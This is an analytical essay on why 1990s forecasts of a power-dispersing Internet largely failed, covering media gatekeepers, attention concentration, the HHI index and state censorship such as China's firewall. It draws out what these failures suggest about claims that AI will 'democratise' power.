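# Failed forecasts of a decentralising internet and what they teach about AI and power

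## What was forecast, and what counts as power being dispersed

In the 1990s, as the Internet spread from universities into homes and offices, many writers, officials and business people forecast that it would take power away from broadcasters, governments, middlemen and large firms. Some power did disperse, because anyone with a connection can now publish to the world, which in 1990 took a printing press or a transmitter. But a few companies came to hold most of the audiences, sales, data and infrastructure, and states regained much of the control they had seemed about to lose. Forecasters now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI), saying that open or cheap systems will disperse power that a few companies hold today. How much the older forecasts can teach us about the newer ones depends on what people predicted in the 1990s and on what counts as power being dispersed, which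 is hard to define.

### From packets to power

A traditional telephone network uses circuit switching, which reserves a line between two callers until they hang up. Packet switching needs no reserved line, because the sending computer splits a message into small addressed packets, machines along the way pass each one towards its destination, and the receiving computer reassembles the message. Groups at MIT, the RAND Corporation and Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed the idea in the 1960s without knowing of one another's work, according to *Brief History of the Internet* (1997), by Leiner, Cerf and other builders of the network. In 1969 the ARPANET, a project of the US Defense Department's research agency, connected its first four computers this way.

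The Internet came from joining such networks together. Robert Kahn, who began that work at the agency in 1972, set four ground rules. Each network would keep its own internal design. Delivery would be best-effort, and the source would resend whatever got lost. The boxes between networks, now called routers, would keep no record of the flows passing through them. And there would be "no global control at the operations level". The result was TCP/IP, a protocol, or shared set of rules for exchanging data. The protocol was open, meaning that the rules were public and anyone could write software that followed them. Any two machines that follow them can connect, whatever their owners want to use the connection for.

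Carpenter's *Architectural Principles of the Internet* (1996), written for the Internet Architecture Board, states that the network should carry packets as efficiently and flexibly as possible, and that everything else should be done at the edges. It adds that nobody owns the Internet and that "there is no centralized control, and nobody can turn it off". A system is decentralised when no single actor can decide for the rest and nobody has to rely on any one actor. The Internet's protocols fit that description about as well as anything does.

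The same reasoning was extended to politics. If power had rested on scarce presses, broadcasting licences or shelf space, then a network without those scarcities should disperse it. Officials as well as enthusiasts reasoned this way. WNYC Studios' *Digital Delusion*, a radio segment, recalls the US Supreme Court's 1997 remark that anyone with a phone line could become a "town crier". It also includes Michael Powell, then the chief US broadcasting regulator, citing the Internet's "democratizing effect" in 2002 as a reason to regulate broadcasters less.

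The conclusion does not follow from the design alone. Kahn's rule against global control applied to only one layer, the delivery of packets. A layer is one level of a technology on which others depend, such as cables, protocols, hosting or applications. Routers forward packets to a site with a hundred million readers in the same way as to a site with none, so a decentralised protocol is compatible with almost any distribution of readers, customers or servers. The design was also not quite as free of central points as the slogan suggests, since Carpenter's own principles include a single naming structure for the whole network. The document that sets out those principles opens with a warning that engineers will later drop ideas that now seem sacred.

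Leiner and colleagues give the sharing of expensive computers as a major motive for building the ARPANET. They say the popular story that it was designed to survive a nuclear war is a false rumour, which grew out of unrelated work at RAND on secure voice communication. They add that later work on joining networks did stress the ability to withstand large losses.

### The Elon collections

The fullest evidence of what people forecast is *Forecasting the Internet*, a 2002 study from Elon University. Book, Frontani and a team of students catalogued 244 predictions made between 1993, when the first consumer-friendly Web browser appeared, and 1995, when US federal funding of the network ended. They drew mainly on The New York Times and the magazine Wired, and added Time, Newsweek, other large newspapers and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They searched the press database Lexis-Nexis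 for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast", and for older names such as "information superhighway". For each prediction, they recorded who made it, its field, and whether it described a use of the Internet, a change in society, or both.

They borrowed that last scheme from the social scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who in 1983 sorted 186 old predictions about the telephone. Their nine themes include the transformation of society and the economy, privacy, schools, professions and the supply of bandwidth. Most of the telephone forecasts were about the economics of the service, while the Internet forecasts were more often about the free exchange of ideas. This is a little worrying, because Pool found that the best telephone forecasters were those who considered markets and technology together.

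The collection is a limited sample. It contains what editors chose to print, and Wired hired experts to write about other experts and often about themselves. The great majority of the forecasters had a stake in the network, and most of the doubters were journalists covering the visionaries. The cataloguing is also inconsistent. The appendix includes banking forecasts from 1990, which is outside the stated period, and the text describes spam as a focus of early predictions while the conclusion reports only one reference to it. One sentence, about the novelty of commercial sites wearing off, is treated as a forecast of competition in one place and of boom and bust in another.

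Book and Frontani did not grade the forecasts because they considered most of them too vague to measure. They still conclude that the successful predictions far outweigh what the forecasters missed, but a catalogue of ungraded forecasts does not support that conclusion.

A larger collection followed in 2003. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which Janna Anderson compiled with 65 undergraduates, holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. The team started from a list of 200 "Internet personalities" and found predictions in nearly 500 publications, so the database probably includes few people whom later writers had forgotten. Elon University calls it a sample and says Bill Gates and Negroponte are slightly over-represented because both wrote predictive books. It did not grade these statements either. Elon University's *Digital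 Life 2020* (2020) later checked different forecasts, comparing eight trends expected in four surveys of experts from between 2005 and 2011 with what had happened since. The 1990s collections are therefore good evidence of which claims were circulating and who made them, but not of how often such claims failed.

### Speaking, being heard, selling, governing, owning

Many of the forecasts conflated kinds of power that don't always spread together. Daniel Max, a computer specialist in London whom Book and Frontani quote, expected censors, editors and studio executives to disappear, since "anyone can publish; anyone can read what is published". He was describing the power to speak, which did spread. The power to be heard is different, because readers' time is limited and a page that anyone can read may have no readers. The political scientist Matthew Hindman, who studied online politics in the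 United States, told Harvard's Shorenstein Center in 2010 that there is "a difference between speaking in politics and being heard in politics".

Selling has a similar problem. One forecast from 1992 was that Montana would trade alfalfa cubes for Estonian potato vodka over the network. But a farmer who can reach Estonian buyers only through one website has replaced the old middleman with a gatekeeper, an actor that others must go through to reach an audience, a customer or a capability. If the website also sets the terms on which farmers and buyers meet, it is a platform, and whoever runs it can decide how much of the price the farmer keeps.

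Governing means making rules that others have to follow. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos observed that people in China and Iraq were talking to people in the United States without their governments knowing, and wondered whether international boundaries still meant anything. People who escape a government's notice gain freedom, but the government keeps its power to legislate, arrest and license. Companies can govern too. *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (Benkler, 2016) describes how Apple blocked iPhone apps it disapproved of, including one for browsing US diplomatic cables on WikiLeaks. The cables stayed on the Web, but Apple decided which apps its customers could install to read them.

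The last kind of power is ownership of the infrastructure. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expected private telephone and cable companies to carry most traffic into the home. The writer Robert Coover thought that if such companies blocked access to the wiring, pirate satellite ships would get round them. People can speak and sell for years on machines someone else owns, and see the owner's power only when the owner changes the terms.

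Benkler divides power a little differently, into institutional, technical and market power. He holds that the original Internet decentralised all three together, and that later developments such as mobile and cloud computing introduced new points of control. If he is right, the early observers saw a real dispersal of power and took it to be permanent.

### Four senses of "democratise"

Discussions of AI have the same problem, mostly because of the word "democratise". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: wider use of AI, wider ability to build it, a wider share of the profits, and wider control over how developers and governments handle it. The company Stability AI used the first sense when it said that its image generator would let billions of people make art. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used two senses in one recording.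 He wanted hundreds of millions or billions of people to be able to build with AI, and he later said that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast.

Distinguishing these senses requires three technical terms. Compute is the computing hardware and time needed to train or run an AI model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model has open weights when its developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download and run, usually without the training data.

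Publishing the weights of a good model lets more people build with it. How many more depends on who has the compute to run it, and Seger and colleagues stress that skills and coordination matter too. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers worked for a year on the open language model BLOOM, with coordination from the start-up Hugging Face and funding from the French government. Publishing the weights does not by itself determine who profits, and it may even conflict with giving the public more control over AI. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, and others could use it to find toxins, so the public might well vote to restrict it. Following that vote would democratise control but reduce the number of people able to build with the tool.

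Even so, writers have tended to use "democratisation" to mean wider access. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) describes earlier research that defined the word by affordability, or by how equal access to compute was between technology companies and less wealthy universities. By contrast, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) reserves "democratic" for collective decisions in which the participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. Both usages are legitimate, but evidence of wider access is not evidence of wider control, and a claim that a system democratises AI is incomplete unless it specifies which of the four meanings is intended.

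### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of something measurable, such as audience, sales or computing power. The simplest measure is market share, the percentage that belongs to the leader or to the largest few. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in the whole field by squaring every firm's percentage share and adding up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

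On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a market with shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent scores 90² + 5² + 5² = 8,150. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, treats markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which US regulators were still using for AI deals in January 2026 (Brown, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, 2026). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 1.2 for the 90-5-5 market and between five and six at the 1,800 threshold.

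Because the index squares each firm's share, very small firms barely affect it. Suppose the two 5 percent firms close and a thousand newcomers replace them, each with 0.01 percent of the market. The number of firms rises from 3 to 1,001, but the index falls only from 8,150 to about 8,100. Someone counting sellers would report a huge increase in opportunity, while the index would show almost no change. Both findings would be correct, and much of the argument about the Internet has been a disagreement of this kind.

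A score on the index depends on how the market is defined, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* requires the market to be defined first. A shop with 90 percent of online book sales might have 30 percent of all book sales. The index also does not measure dependence on suppliers in another market. Ten equal firms score 1,000 in their own market even if they all rent their servers from one supplier, whose market scores 10,000. The thresholds are for judging mergers, so 1,800 has no special meaning for audiences in politics or for ownership of compute.

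### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about the future could later agree on whether it came true. For that, it must name an actor, a quantity and a date. Most of the statements that Book and Frontani collected lack at least one of these, and phrases such as "in the years ahead" were typical. Time magazine's board of economists gave an extreme example: "The Internet will transform nearly everything, mostly for good."

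A few forecasters gave numbers. Vinton Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Kahn, expected 300 million users by the end of the decade, and Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, predicted that online shopping would make up 5 percent of all retail purchases by the decade's end. Even Chalk's forecast is incomplete, since his words as quoted don't specify the country or whether to count purchases by number or value. All three forecasts concern growth, which doesn't show whether power is dispersed, since 5 percent of retail could go to one shop or to ten thousand.

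Forecasts about power itself were worded more loosely. Bill Gates expected smaller companies to write most of the software for the information highway. He might be right if we count programs but wrong if we count hours of use, and he set no date. Marc Andreessen, whose company Netscape sold the first commercial browser, said of the Internet that "no single company will control everything". That would hold even if three companies split every online market equally, which would give a concentration index of about 3,300. A more testable forecast would have been that, at the end of 2005, no company would take more than 20 percent of US spending on online advertising. This covers only one kind of power at one layer, but anyone with the sales figures could have checked it in 2006.

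## The forecast that mass media would lose its gatekeepers

In 1990 anyone in the United States who wanted to reach a large audience had to get past an editor, a station manager or a record label. The writer George Gilder argued that cheap computers would soon remove these gatekeepers. Over the next fifteen years the head of a university laboratory, a law professor and several advocates of blogging reached similar conclusions for different reasons. They were right that publishing would become cheap but mostly wrong about who would be heard, largely because they underestimated what it takes to win and keep an audience.

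### Gilder's argument from the microchip

Gilder made the forecast in *Life After Television*, first published in 1990 and much enlarged a few years later. He started from the fact that the computing power a dollar bought was doubling every 18 months. In *Digital Dark Horse*, an essay for a Forbes magazine, Gilder (1993) called the consequence the "law of the microcosm". A single chip gains power faster than a system built from many chips, so it increasingly makes sense to process data on the user's own machine instead of a large, shared central one. Computing had already moved this way when personal computers displaced mainframes.

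Gilder thought television still had the mainframe's design, in which the station chose what to show and the set could only display it. He blamed expensive processors and a shortage of channels. He expected cheaper chips to solve the first problem, and fibre-optic cable and better use of the radio spectrum to solve the second. Each home would then own a "teleputer", a networked computer that could receive, process and send video. If every terminal could transmit, there could be as many channels as computers, and nobody would have to ask a broadcaster for airtime. FEE's review *Life After Television* (1995) quotes his conclusion that a network of equals would emerge "in place of the broadcast pyramid".

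The argument also depended on viewers spreading out across the new channels, because people with a million channels might all watch the same ten. Gilder believed that broadcasters made crude programmes because a few channels had to please everybody, and crude tastes were the ones people had in common. He expected viewers with a free choice to each watch what they liked best. In a 1994 article in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that the maker of a programme about Canaletto or cowboy poetry would reach everyone in the industrialised world who shared the interest. The interviewer in EDUCAUSE's *Talking with George Gilder* asked why trials of interactive television in California and Denver had then won so little loyalty from subscribers. Gilder blamed the television set, which he thought made people passive. That may have been true, but it still left him without evidence that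 viewers would spread out.

Unlike most forecasters of the time, Gilder gave dates. In the same 1994 article, according to another entry from Elon University, he predicted that personal computers would unseat "the emperors of the mass media" within ten years. In the book, as Elon University records, he wrote that the industries built around the telephone and the television "will not survive the century". Both dates passed with the industries intact. According to Nielsen, which measures American television viewing, streaming overtook broadcast and cable combined only in May 2025, by 44.8 percent to 44.2. The decline Gilder expected did come, about two decades late. But viewers fetch streamed programmes from the data centres of a few companies, not through a network of equals, and one service, YouTube, had 12.5 percent of all television viewing that month.

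Gilder also expected newspapers to win, because their readers already chose what to read, text took little bandwidth, and screens would eliminate printing and delivery. He thought this last change could save the Knight-Ridder chain some $700 million, or between half and two-thirds of its costs. Advertising brought in about 80 percent of many papers' revenue, and he recognised that the electronic newspaper's success would depend on it, but he assumed that newspapers would be the ones selling the advertisements. *Stickier News* (Hindman, 2015) reports that American papers had lost three-quarters of their print advertising revenue in a decade, after inflation, along with a third of their newsroom jobs and about half of their print circulation. Gilder was right that advertisers would pay for precise targeting, but he did not consider that a company with no reporters might offer it.

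### Negroponte's four qualities and Volokh's cheap speech

Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, relied less on a causal mechanism in his argument. In a passage of *Being Digital* (1995) that Elon University reproduces, he wrote that the digital age had four qualities that would ensure its triumph: "decentralizing, globalizing, harmonizing, and empowering". He compared it to a force of nature that nobody could stop. As an example of decentralization, he said the "monolithic empires" of mass media were dissolving into cottage industries. Greenwell (2019) compares this claim with what happened later in *Requiem for the World Wide Web*.

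Negroponte forecast products very well. The interviewer in *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital* credits him with predicting streaming video, personalised media and the touchscreen, and Negroponte replies that he was mostly describing what he saw around him at MIT. But these successes don't bear on his forecast about media empires. Either a cottage industry or a monopoly can produce a personalised newspaper, and Greenwell points out that the monopoly may do it better because it has more readers' habits to learn from.

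Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguished more carefully between publishing and reaching people. In *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995), he argued that the media favoured the rich and the popular because distribution was expensive. Shops had limited shelf space, and publishers backed only what they expected to cover its costs. He predicted that electronic delivery would remove most of those costs and shift control from intermediaries to speakers and listeners. An album that cost $8 to $15 in a shop might cost $3 to $5 when delivered electronically. A columnist with 30,000 subscribers could earn $150 a day by receiving half a cent of each subscriber's payment for a daily column.

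Volokh raised the main objection himself. The power to make speech globally available, he wrote, "isn't the power to make it globally heard" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995*, 2025). He accepted that well-funded speakers would still draw more readers, but he thought that reviews and word of mouth would make money matter a good deal less. He also saw that new intermediaries would replace the old ones, but he argued that they would be weak. Listeners who disliked a reviewer's taste could switch to another. If one online music shop refused to carry gangsta rap, a rival would take the business, since setting up a shop would need only some computers and software. He calculated that a shop with 1 percent of the American market could take in almost $10 million a year by adding a dollar to the price of each album.

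Much of what Volokh forecast has happened. Listeners can play nearly any recording, viewers can watch what they like when they like, and some columnists earn their living from paid newsletters. Volokh also foresaw that newspapers would lose much of their classified advertising, that people would have less news in common, and that extremist groups too poor to print would be able to reach an audience. Twenty-five years later, Magarian (2021) still judged the forecast fundamentally optimistic, and that optimism depended on the expectation that intermediaries would be weak. Volokh's estimate of the cost of a new service included equipment but not the cost of winning customers from a service they already used. A later writer on The Volokh Conspiracy described today's private platforms as "the same sorts of oligarchic intermediaries" that people had been excited to cut out.

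### The blog years

Ten years later, blogs seemed to confirm the forecast. Greenwell cites an estimate that 35 million Americans were reading them in 2005. The journalist Dan Gillmor, whose lecture that year was published as *Citizen Journalism*, thought the Internet had permanently changed the balance between those who owned the means to publish and those with something to say. His publisher, O'Reilly, went further in its description of his book *We the Media*, saying that "Big Media has lost its monopoly on the news". But in the text of the lecture kept by the University of Michigan, Gillmor says he does not want the big media to disappear and hopes they will work with what he calls the "former audience".

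The legal scholar Yochai Benkler supplied the theory behind this forecast in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), which identified two differences between the mass media and the network. First, messages in the mass media run one way, from a hub to the people at the ends, while any point on the network can connect to any other. Second, the cost of communicating no longer keeps people on the network from speaking to strangers far outside their own circle. Gilder had argued much the same, but he also claimed that television was about to die. Benkler also proposed an answer to the problem of being heard.

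Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made the boldest version of this forecast in the magazine's *We Are the Web* (2005). He reported that Americans had published 175,000 books and more than 30,000 albums in the previous year, and that people worldwide had started 14 million blogs. He extrapolated that everyone alive would, on average, write a song, a book and a program, make a video and keep a weblog. Kelly put this under the heading "2015", and people often remember it as a forecast for that year, but he wrote only that it would happen "in the near future", which makes it hard to prove wrong.

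Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on Kelly's forecast for books. At 175,000 books a year, a country of about 300 million people would need some 1,700 years to publish one book per person, and 170 years at ten times that rate. Kelly was much closer to the truth about videos and short posts than the television executives who had told him that audiences would stay passive.

Kelly was wrong about the audience. He imagined everyone uploading far more than they downloaded and concluded that "the audience increasingly doesn't matter". But every download is one person receiving something that another person uploaded, so if people upload more than they download, the average item reaches less than one person. Ordinary people could not have taken over the broadcasters' influence in such a world, because it would have many speakers and hardly any listeners.

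In the newspaper version, *Unto us the Machine is born*, Kelly (2005) does make a dated prediction that bears on gatekeepers. He wrote that by 2015 the Web would be the only operating system worth writing software for, and that it would not matter which device people used. In 2015 developers were writing for Apple's and Google's phone operating systems, and each company ran the main app store for its own system.

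### Who holds the audience and the money

The old media lost both revenue and authority. In September 2025 Gallup found that 28 percent of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, compared with 72 percent in 1976. The Internet cannot explain the whole fall, because the figure had already dropped to 53 percent in 1997, when most homes were offline. Greenwell doubts that the press barons lost much political power, and cites the British tabloids' campaign before the 2016 vote to leave the European Union and the part Rupert Murdoch's outlets played in removing an Australian prime minister in 2018. These cases are suggestive, but nobody knows how either would have turned out without the newspapers.

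Most of what the old media lost went to a few large companies rather than to small publishers. In 2015 Hindman reported that the five largest Web companies took 64 percent of online advertising spending and the top fifty took 90 percent. That spending has grown greatly since. In 2025 Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, earned about $295 billion from advertising, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $196 billion. The advertising group WPP Media estimated that year's worldwide advertising spending across all media at about $1.14 trillion, so the two companies took roughly 43 percent. Their true share is a little lower, because Google passes some of its revenue on to the sites that carry its advertisements.

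Audiences for news have moved the same way. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54 percent of Americans had got news from social media or video platforms in the past week, compared with 50 percent from television. Many of the people they watched on those platforms were individuals with a camera, as Gilder and Gillmor had hoped. But the platform uses software to choose whose video appears next, and it sets the creator's share of the advertising money.

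Small publishers with their own sites have done badly, especially in local news. Hindman studied 100 American media markets using the browsing records of 250,000 people. He found 1,057 local news sites owned by newspapers or broadcasters, and only 17 that were purely online. All news drew about 3 percent of Web traffic, and local news about half of 1 percent. The data are from 2010 and leave out phones, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, cheap publishing had been available for fifteen years by then, and hardly any of the new local outlets had enough readers to appear in the data.

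### Why an audience is expensive

Hindman has the fullest explanation. Putting a page online costs almost nothing, but getting people to visit, stay and return costs a great deal. He calls a site's ability to attract and keep visitors its stickiness. Newspapers used to pay for trucks to reach their readers. The distribution costs Hindman lists in *The Internet Trap* (2018) include a constant supply of new material, site design, personalisation, headline testing, search engine optimisation, bought traffic and mobile apps.

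Many of these costs barely depend on the number of users, so the cost per user falls as a site grows. A $100,000 redesign would cost $10 per reader for a site with 10,000 readers and one cent per reader for a site with ten million. Economists call advantages that grow with size "increasing returns". Printing has them too, since the first copy of a newspaper costs far more than the second, but Hindman argues that the Web has more kinds than the optimists noticed.

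Speed is one advantage large sites have over small ones. In early 2000, Google gave some users 20, 25 or 30 search results instead of ten. Six weeks later, the people who got 30 were making 20 percent fewer searches. The longer page took 0.9 seconds to load instead of 0.4, as Hindman recounts, and the extra half-second had made people slightly less likely to come back each time. If the loss was steady, it was about 3.7 percent a week. Companies make their sites faster by building data centres, which small publishers cannot afford.

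Large sites can also measure effects that small ones can't, as the experiment illustrates. If 10 percent of visitors return the next day and a new layout would raise this to 10.1 percent, a site needs about 1.4 million visitors in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A local paper with 50,000 readers can detect a rise to 11 percent, but it can't detect most of the small improvements that a large site finds and keeps.

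Personalisation works better with more data, because software with data on more readers makes better guesses about the next one. Readers also stick to sites they know how to use. Large sites have an advantage in advertising too. Local papers used to charge advertisers extra because they reached one particular town, but a company with data on hundreds of millions of people can show ads only to likely customers in that town. A large site therefore spends less and earns more per user.

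Social networks also have a network effect, which makes the service more valuable to each user as more people join. One of Hindman's cases, which Greenwell retells, is Campus Network, a site that spread quickly through Columbia University in 2004 and grew to hundreds of thousands of users. It had blogs and discussions across profiles before Facebook did. But Facebook pursued investors and advertisers more aggressively and hired and expanded faster, and Campus Network closed in 2006. The comparison can't prove much, because it covers only two companies, picked after the winner was known, and Facebook was also better looking and easier to join. It does show that a rival with a good product and almost no publishing costs could still fail for lack of money to grow.

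### Compounding, and how stable the leaders are

Small advantages matter because they compound. Take two sites of equal size, one of which grows 1 percent a month faster than the other. After n months the ratio of their audiences is

ratio = 1.01ⁿ

which gives 1.8 after five years (n = 60) and 3.3 after ten (n = 120). If the two sites share the whole market, the leader's part rises from 50 percent to about 64 and then to about 77. The concentration index goes from 5,000 to about 5,400 and then 6,400, although neither site has bought the other, done anything unfair or made a product that most users would call much better.

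Hindman sees this process in the history of blogging. From about 1998 to 2003, the overwhelming majority of blogs had a single author. Readers favoured blogs that posted often. A blogger who took a holiday could lose most of their audience and need weeks or months to win it back, which is why guest bloggers exist. By the mid-2000s, most of the best-known bloggers had joined together in larger blogs or moved to the sites of news organisations. Those who did neither could keep writing, but their competitors outgrew them.

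The formula's weakness is that it assumes the advantage lasts. If the slower site copies the faster one's improvements after two years, the ratio stops at about 1.3. So it matters how often leaders lose their places. Hindman tried to measure this with the tracking company Hitwise's daily records of the top 300 sites from July 2005 to June 2008. He modelled traffic as a random process in which the size of a site's ups and downs depends on how big the site is. Traffic to the ten largest sites was very stable, while sites below about twenty-fifth place kept changing rank. A newcomer could easily rise from 250th to 150th, but such a rise was little evidence that it would reach the top.

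A reviewer of *The Internet Trap* (2018) for the American Library Association complained that these data were very old and left out mobile phones and apps. George Washington University's publicity for the book claims that graduate students in a garage can no longer beat Google, as a matter of mathematics. Three years of traffic data cannot establish that. Yahoo, one of the four companies that together held a third of Web traffic by Hindman's figures, has since shrunk to a minor business. TikTok came from outside that group and passed a billion users in 2021. Its rise still fits Hindman's account of costs better than it fits the idea of a garage startup, because its owner was already a large company and spent heavily on advertising to find users. The evidence suggests that the leading companies can change while the leaders' share stays high.

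### Is attention as concentrated online as off?

Traffic and links on the Web roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which a few sites have enormous numbers and most have almost none. The number of sites with at least k incoming links falls in proportion to a fixed power of k:

N(k) ∝ k⁻ᵃ

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert offered a simple explanation of how popular pages can gain links faster than others without a gatekeeper. People tend to link to pages they have come across, and they tend to come across pages that already have many links.

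In the simplest version, the second-ranked site has half the traffic of the first, the third-ranked site has a third, and so on. With a million sites, the first gets about 7 percent of all visits and the top ten get about 20 percent, while the bottom 500,000 share less than 5 percent. Although traffic is very unequal, it scores only about 80 on the concentration index, a level no regulator would call concentrated.

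In his 2008 book, which Wihbey quotes, Hindman found that online audience concentration "equals or exceeds that found in most traditional media", and that readership of political writing was far more unequal than voting, volunteering or even giving money to campaigns.

Benkler had already answered an earlier version of this charge. He accepted the power law but thought critics should compare the Web with the mass media, not with an ideal in which everyone is heard equally. He also argued that the overall curve hides the way sites cluster around shared interests. Inside a small cluster attention is spread much more evenly, so a new writer on an obscure subject can be heard by the people who care about it. Writers at the leading sites in each cluster read the smaller sites and link to the best of what they find, and writers at the leading sites of larger clusters read them in turn. A discovery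 by an unknown person can reach a national audience this way without an owner's permission, whereas at a television network it would first have had to get past a handful of editors.

Benkler's argument is sound but incomplete, and it is compatible with Hindman's numbers. Hindman measured how readers were distributed, while Benkler described how an item could spread. Some items from obscure sites can reach a large audience even if a few sites have most of the readers, just as some poor people can become rich in a country with very unequal incomes. How often this happens is an empirical question. Benkler supported his answer mainly with successful cases, such as the bloggers and activists who exposed flaws in American voting machines, but cases of good work that nobody picked up are much harder to collect.

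The larger difficulty is that new writers used to gain readers through links, and thousands of independent writers decided what to link to. Many readers have since moved to feeds, and in each feed one company's software chooses what everyone sees. A new writer can still find an audience there, sometimes overnight, but the company can change how it selects posts whenever it likes.

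## The forecast that governments would lose control

Many of the writers who expected broadcasters to lose their audiences also expected governments to lose control over citizens. A network that crossed national borders and had no headquarters looked very hard to censor or police, and for a few years it was. States have since learned to filter the Internet, monitor it and shut it down, although the forecasters were right about some things, including encryption.

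### What Barlow, Gilder and Clinton expected

On 8 February 1996, US President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that included the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to display indecent material online where children could see it. John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in reply while at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the email he sent with it, he complained that the law would punish people for words he had heard senators use in their cafeteria.

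Barlow claimed that governments had no moral right to rule people who had never consented to be ruled, and that in practice they could not do it, because they lacked "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that cyberspace lay outside their borders, that their laws were about physical things, and that people online had no bodies to coerce. He accused seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, of putting up guard posts, and admitted that these might work for a short time. He also wrote that people online would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This was a large concession, because everyone who posts online has a body that the police can find.

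George Gilder wrote in *Life After Television* that police states could not endure because the computer "increases the powers of the people far faster than the powers of surveillance". Nicholas Negroponte was more careful, writing in a 1995 column that the nation-state "may go away". Both passages are in Elon University's database.

By 2000 Clinton was making a similar forecast. He gave his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000) to persuade Congress to grant China permanent normal trading status. People remember his joke that cracking down on the Internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but he also argued that the Chinese state, which had been most people's employer, landlord and shopkeeper, would have fewer ways to control them as they left state firms. Meanwhile, the number of Internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million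 in a year. Clinton did say that joining the World Trade Organization would not guarantee political reform. He was less careful about the crackdown, which he took as proof of how much the changes threatened the status quo. The crackdown was good evidence that China's leaders were worried, but it gave little reason to think they would fail.

### Borders, payments, cables and bodies

The forecast depended on the beliefs that the network had no borders, had no centre for a government to seize, and would get round any censorship. John Gilmore, another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in 1993 that the Net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. All three beliefs describe the delivery of packets fairly well. But a government doesn't need to control packets everywhere if it has a company, a cable or a person within its reach.

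The belief about borders failed early. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from buying Nazi memorabilia through its auction pages. Yahoo first called this censorship and then said it could not tell which visitors were French, as Shea recounts in *Sovereignty in cyberspace*. The court consulted three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP. They estimated that IP addresses alone would identify about 70 percent of French users, because providers receive addresses in blocks and a database can match most blocks to a country. Yahoo later used filtering software that worked this way.

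The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu began their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) with this case. They argued that governments control the Internet mainly through intermediaries on their own territory, and that a law can work without stopping everyone if it makes breaking the rules difficult or expensive enough. Yahoo had a French subsidiary that the court could fine.

Governments could also enforce their laws through payments. American police could not easily raid a gambling site in the Caribbean, but in 2002 New York's attorney general got Citibank to refuse credit card payments to such sites. In 2006 Congress made it illegal for the sites to accept most payments from Americans. They stayed online but lost much of their American business.

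Cables are easier still to control, because they come ashore or cross a border at known places. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every Internet provider to send its international traffic through ElKat, a company the state had nationalised that month. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, points out that this makes surveillance and censorship easy. Armed groups can also cut off access. In September 2020 Houthi forces in Yemen cut fibre-optic cables and left two districts offline for 523 days, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

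Governments can also arrest people. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities imprisoned around 50,000 people during Iran's protests of January 2026, some of whom had only criticised the government on social media.

### How China filters the Internet

On 1 February 1996, a week before Barlow wrote the Declaration, China's government ruled that all international Internet traffic had to use channels provided by its telecommunications ministry. Routers can send packets around censorship only if another route exists, and the rule gave the state control of every legal one. Routers can also detect a broken cable more readily than a filter. If a filter discards only some packets, the connection still works, so routers keep sending traffic along it.

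When someone in Shanghai tries to open a banned news site, the browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system, the Internet's shared directory. Filtering equipment detects the request and sends back a false address, which usually arrives before the true one. If the user already knows the true address, a network gateway can discard every packet going to it.

Blocking an address also blocks any permitted sites that share it. The equipment can instead look for the site's name, which browsers usually send unencrypted even when they encrypt everything after it, and then send both computers a forged instruction to close the connection. A virtual private network (VPN) avoids these blocks by encrypting the user's traffic and sending it to a machine abroad that the censors haven't blocked. The censors then look for traffic that resembles a VPN's, contact the suspect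 machine, and block it if it responds like a VPN.

Together, these systems make up the Great Firewall, which blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp, among many others. The Internet Society notes that Chinese companies offer similar services and comply with the government's demands for censorship and surveillance. A user in Shanghai therefore gives up less by not bypassing the firewall. China has also required people to register for Internet services under their real names since at least 2012, so whoever writes a forbidden post is usually easy to find.

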